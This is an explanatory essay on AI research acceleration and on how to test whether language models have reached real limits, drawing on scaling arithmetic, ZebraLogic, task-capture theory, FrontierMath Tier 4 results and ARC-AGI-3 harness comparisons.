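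Experiments may be one such bottleneck. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. If every new idea needs a large experiment, additional AI researchers will mostly wait for computers. Some algorithmic improvements also help only in larger training runs, so they do little if the supply of computing power stops growing.

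AI systems may also use up the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps harvest apples but picks only the low-hanging ones. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, looked for this pattern in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that each additional 1 percent took people about 16 hours of work. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, then tried to improve an already highly optimized version and made only small contributions.

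Feedback through the economy works in the other direction, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can make progress accelerate even when research feedback alone is too weak to do so. Their calibration leaves out this economic feedback, partly because they expect it to work more slowly. Opposition to data centers could weaken it. In the United States, local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

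### A steady rise in the index

The capability index has risen steadily since 2024. Epoch AI estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. It later estimated the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

Growing inputs could account for this rate without any feedback from AI. If training computation increases four- to fivefold each year and efficiency triples, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold. At 6.5 points for each e-fold increase in effective compute, the predicted gain is 16 to 18 points a year. If efficiency tripled but training computation stayed constant, the predicted gain would be only 7 points a year.

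The 2024 speedup probably came too early to result from AI helping with research. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, points out that it began at least 18 months before coding assistants became useful to researchers, and suggests that it happened because developers were expanding new, expensive training methods from a low starting point.

Other measures look less steady. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outside estimates of Claude Mythos Preview's Epoch score were on trend, but that on Anthropic's own version of the index, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. His best guess is that Anthropic's version includes more coding and agent tasks, which may matter more for AI research than the advanced mathematics that drives Epoch's index.

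A steady index also can't rule out that feedback has already passed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, much as epidemiologists calculate how many people each patient infects. In its model, improvements can begin to amplify each other before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without such amplification. Forethought likewise concludes that measurements over a limited range can't establish whether growth will eventually become explosive, because that depends on how feedback changes at capability levels no system has reached.

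## How to test whether a limit is real

One failure can't show that a model has reached a hard limit. A model that fails with 20 items might succeed with more parameters, more training data or more time to reason. A better test gives models increasing amounts of one of these resources and measures the number of items at which they start to fail each time. How that number changes helps identify the kind of limit.

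### Four curves

Suppose models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters attempt the same task, and the smallest model's accuracy falls below 50 percent at n = 20. If the capacity a model can use for the task is proportional to its number of parameters, the arithmetic used for growth rates gives four different predictions.

| Kind of limit | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | Effect of each tenfold step |
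|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage, with a fixed amount per item | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | Multiplies n by 10 |
| Quadratic cost | 20 | 63 | 200 | Multiplies n by 3.2 |
| Exhaustive search of 2ⁿ candidates | 20 | 23.3 | 26.6 | Adds 3.3 |
| Hard limit | 20 | 20 | 20 | None |

Two models are sometimes too few to distinguish a quadratic cost from exhaustive search. If the smallest model breaks at n = 2, the next one breaks at 6.3 under a quadratic cost and at 5.3 under exhaustive search, which are hard to tell apart. The third model makes the difference clear, because it breaks at 20 under a quadratic cost and at 8.6 under exhaustive search. If the smallest model breaks at 1,000 instead, the next one breaks at 1,003 under exhaustive search, and few experiments could distinguish that from no change.

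If performance stops improving as researchers increase one resource, that is evidence only about that resource. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments with shuffled objects, extra layers helped much more than extra width, so someone who varied only the width might have suspected a hard limit. Commercial models are difficult to use for this kind of test because larger ones usually have different training data as well.

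Experiments can't prove a hard limit. Even if the largest problem size that systems can reliably solve appears constant as each resource increases, it might be rising too slowly to detect, or it might start to rise only beyond the largest system tested. Only a mathematical proof can rule out these possibilities. But a single system that reliably solves problems larger than a claimed hard limit allows is enough to refute it.

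### How many instances to test

Measured accuracy on N random instances has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true accuracy. Near the breaking point, where p is about one half, 100 instances give a standard error of 5 percentage points.

The resulting error in the breaking point depends on how steeply accuracy falls. If each extra item lowers accuracy by 10 points, an error of 5 points shifts the breaking point by half an item. The difference between two models' breaking points then has a standard error of about 0.7 items. Exhaustive search predicts a difference of 3.3 items, almost five times the standard error. Testing each model on 100 instances is therefore enough to distinguish exhaustive search from a hard limit.

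If each extra item lowers accuracy by only 2 points, the standard error of the difference is 3.5 items, and chance could easily hide the effect. Making the difference three times its standard error would take about 1,000 instances per model. Comparing the smallest model with the largest doubles the predicted difference and reduces the number needed to about 250 per model. These figures account only for random variation in which instances the researchers draw. Retraining the same design can also change the breaking point, so each size needs several training runs.

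### Controls

New random instances prevent a model from succeeding by reproducing a solution from its training data. Each instance also needs a proof that it can be solved. Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" originally counted it as a failure when models didn't solve some River Crossing puzzles that were impossible.

Faulty questions can create a false limit on scores, even in a carefully made test. FrontierMath is a set of mostly unpublished problems that expert mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Of the 50 in the hardest tier, Epoch corrected 12 and removed seven. If the official answers to all 19 had been wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62 percent on that tier. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that less than 70 percent of FrontierMath was within reach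 of the models of the time. Errors in the problems may explain part of that apparent limit.

Researchers also have to separate the length of an answer from the difficulty of finding it. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors per move in the Tower of Hanoi, it can complete about ten times as many moves, but this adds only about 3.3 disks because each disk doubles the number of moves. A graph of performance against the number of disks would therefore look like one for a problem that requires exhaustive search, although the puzzle requires no search.

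A token budget can create a breaking point of its own. If a solution takes n² tokens, a budget of a million stops every model at n = 1,000. FrontierMath tells the model that it has a limit of 1,000,000 tokens and makes it submit an answer once it has used 660,000. If a paper states its budget, other researchers can raise it and see whether the breaking point moves.

Tools can change the result just as much. FrontierMath lets models run Python code, so its scores don't measure unaided calculation. In its earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, had solved 14 problems that no other system had, while 32 runs of GPT-5 added only one. Results with and without tools measure different abilities, so a test of a limit should report both.

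### Logic grids of increasing size

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) varied the size of the problem space, the size of the model and the amount of reasoning. Its puzzles are logic grids like Einstein's puzzle, with two to six houses and two to six attributes. A grid with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible arrangements, from four in the smallest grid to about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ in the largest. The answer grows only from four entries to 36, so its length is unlikely to explain a collapse in accuracy.

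A program filled in each grid at random, listed clues that were true of it, and removed clues as long as a solver confirmed that only one solution remained. Lin and colleagues generated 40 puzzles for each of the 25 grid sizes and counted an answer as correct only if every entry was right.

The last column below roughly estimates, from their results, the number of arrangements at which accuracy would fall to 50 percent. The estimate assumes that accuracy declines evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between the average sizes of the four groups.

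| Model | Under 10³ arrangements | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ | Estimated breaking point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% | under 40 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 67.8% | 10.4% | 1.5% | 0% | 300 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 1,300 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 1,000 |
| o1-preview | 98.1% | 88.2% | 59.5% | 17.0% | 8 × 10⁸ |
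| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% | 10¹² |

Lin and colleagues call the decline a "curse of complexity" and suggest that it reflects inherent constraints on the models' reasoning. The Llama results don't show a hard limit, because the breaking point rose with each larger model. The number of arrangements at that point grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, as it would under exhaustive search. If that trend continued, a Llama model would need nearly a billion times as many parameters to match o1. Three models and four broad groups are too little data to establish the trend, but they support Lin and colleagues' view that making models larger is, by itself, a poor way to solve these puzzles.

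OpenAI's o1-preview did far better. It wrote an average of 5,346 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle, about ten times as many as GPT-4o, and its estimated breaking point, measured in possible arrangements, was almost a million times higher. If it had checked arrangements one by one, ten times as many tokens would have let it check only about ten times as many arrangements, so it must have used the clues to eliminate many at once. The two models were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning. Lin and colleagues also ran o1 three times and took the best result, which favors it.

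A grid's difficulty depends on more than the number of arrangements, so Lin and colleagues also counted how often a standard solver hit a contradiction and had to backtrack. On puzzles with fewer than 20 such conflicts, o1-preview wrote about 400 hidden tokens per conflict. Beyond about 30 conflicts, the number of tokens stopped rising. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model may have reached its maximum reasoning capacity. Training it to reason for longer, or giving it a larger token budget, would test that explanation.

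The benefit of repeated attempts depended on how the researchers chose among the answers. GPT-4o solved 31.7 percent of the puzzles in one attempt. When it made 128 attempts at each puzzle, at least one was correct for 69.1 percent of the puzzles, but taking a majority vote raised accuracy to only about 38 percent. A short program can check a completed grid against the clues, so a system with such a checker could get close to 69.1 percent without a better model.

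The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025, so their breaking points don't describe current systems.

### When a model has learned a procedure

Training data can also be the resource in such a test. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (Davidovich and Ringel, 2026) uses it to define when a transformer has learned a procedure that works at every size. The transformer first trains on a fixed number of instances up to size T₀. For a larger size T, it may train on C × log(T/T₀) more instances, where C is a constant. It has *captured* the task if this extra training keeps its error rate below any chosen level at every larger size. With C = 1,000 and natural logarithms, going from size 20 to size 200 allows about 2,300 extra instances, and going from 20 to 2,000 allows about 4,600.

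Davidovich and Ringel allow some extra data because attention spreads over more tokens as the input grows, so even a correct method may need adjustment. If they allowed an amount that grew as a power of T, it would be hard to tell such an adjustment from learning the task again.

In the experiments, transformers met this standard for sorting and for a copying task that requires finding an earlier occurrence of a token. They also met it on average for finding a three-token string, although individual training runs varied. They did not meet it for finding the shortest path between two points in a network, finding the maximum flow through a network, or parsing sentences of a formal grammar. For the two network tasks, the extra data required rose faster and faster with size, even for transformers with 40 layers.

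Slow growth is difficult to classify because the largest sizes were at most about 300 times the smallest. Between a 10-fold and a 316-fold increase in size, the extra data grows by a factor of 2.5 if growth is logarithmic, and by a factor of 3 if the total data grows as T^0.1. A noisy experiment might not detect this difference, although only the logarithmic curve meets the definition.

Davidovich and Ringel also prove a bound for infinitely wide transformers with a fixed number of layers. These can represent practically any function, so the bound can't be due to a lack of width. In one well-studied form of training, their output is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training examples. Random sampling can estimate each similarity in time that grows as T³. The number of examples grows only logarithmically, so the whole calculation takes at most on the order of T^(3+ε)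 steps, for any ε above zero.

If such a transformer has captured a task, this calculation solves nearly all typical instances in that time. So the transformer can't capture a task that every method would need substantially longer to solve. Under an unproved assumption about how closely finite networks approximate infinite ones, the exponent falls to 2 + ε, and the bound also covers other forms of training.

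The bound doesn't explain the failures on shortest paths and maximum flow, since Davidovich and Ringel say these problems are easy enough that it doesn't rule them out. They did predict the failure on grammar, but from the tighter bound, which depends on the unproved assumption. The bound also covers only single forward passes. The definition applies to models with a chain of thought too, but they leave the corresponding bound to future work.

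### What a fixed set of problems can show

Many benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with no problem size to increase. Results on them can refute a prediction that AI won't solve those questions. Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, to FrontierMath in July 2025. Most of the problem writers were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who spent several weeks on the research behind each problem.

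Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported a best score of 6.3 percent at the time. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI), puts the best score at launch at about 5 percent. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent. That figure comes from OpenAI itself, which rounds it to 98 percent in its publication *GPT-6 Astra*.

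The scores between those dates come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and 量子位.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.3% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.5 | About 75% | Revised |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Revised |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% to 90.2% | Revised |
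| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Revised |

The revision can't account for most of the rise. Epoch keeps two of the 43 remaining problems public and scores models on the other 41. The 6.3 percent score represents three correct answers. Even if o4-mini had also solved all 12 problems that Epoch later corrected, it would have scored 37 percent on the revised set.

With so few problems, each one is worth 2.4 points, so small differences in score mean little. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those 28 and 55 percent of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. Epoch found that even this 30-point gap wasn't statistically significant.

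Epoch had said on its website that AI might not solve some of the Tier 4 problems for decades. Astra refuted that by solving the last unsolved one. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the problem, said that Astra's solution was close to his own, whereas earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts. Epoch then declared the tier saturated. 量子位 explains that this means each problem has been solved by at least one model, even if no model has solved them all in one run.

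Vague predictions are harder to refute. PC Gamer quoted the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that "in the near term" people without expertise in the area would basically need a semi-expert, perhaps with help from AI and algebra software, to solve FrontierMath problems. He gave no date by which to judge the prediction.

None of these results tests a claim about what happens as n grows. Solving all of Tier 4 shows that any limit lies beyond those problems, but not how far. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 unsolved Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. A system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs. Astra solved two. This low score doesn't establish a limit either, because the test used a single budget and nobody knows how hard the remaining problems are. Repeating it with $3,000 per problem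 would show whether more computation helps.

### Testing a model or a system

The score can also depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. A *harness* is the software that presents each game to the model and carries information between turns. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations.

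| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different levels of effort. At maximum effort, changing the harness raised the score by 36 points and reduced the cost from about $26,000 to $17,000. The harness also changed the effect of extra reasoning. With the Standard harness, low effort scored lower than none, and maximum effort scored much higher than either. With the other harness, all the scores were within about three points of each other. A researcher who saw only the Standard results might conclude that the model couldn't work out the rest of the games, when the main problem was that it lost information between turns.

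An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar effect. The Decoder reported that it scored 7.8 percent on the official leaderboard but 38.3 percent when OpenAI used its own harness with two additional settings. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, told The Decoder that such differences were acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

ARC Prize also tried a third harness that let Astra run code. Astra wrote maze solvers, planning programs and other tools for individual games. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, partly because the human testers had no such help.

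The right harness depends on the claim being tested. The 99.9 percent result is a counterexample to the claim that no AI agent can learn unfamiliar games of this kind, even though the harness contributed to it. The Standard harness is better for comparing models under the same conditions. Neither harness tests a theorem about a single forward pass, because a model runs many passes in every game.
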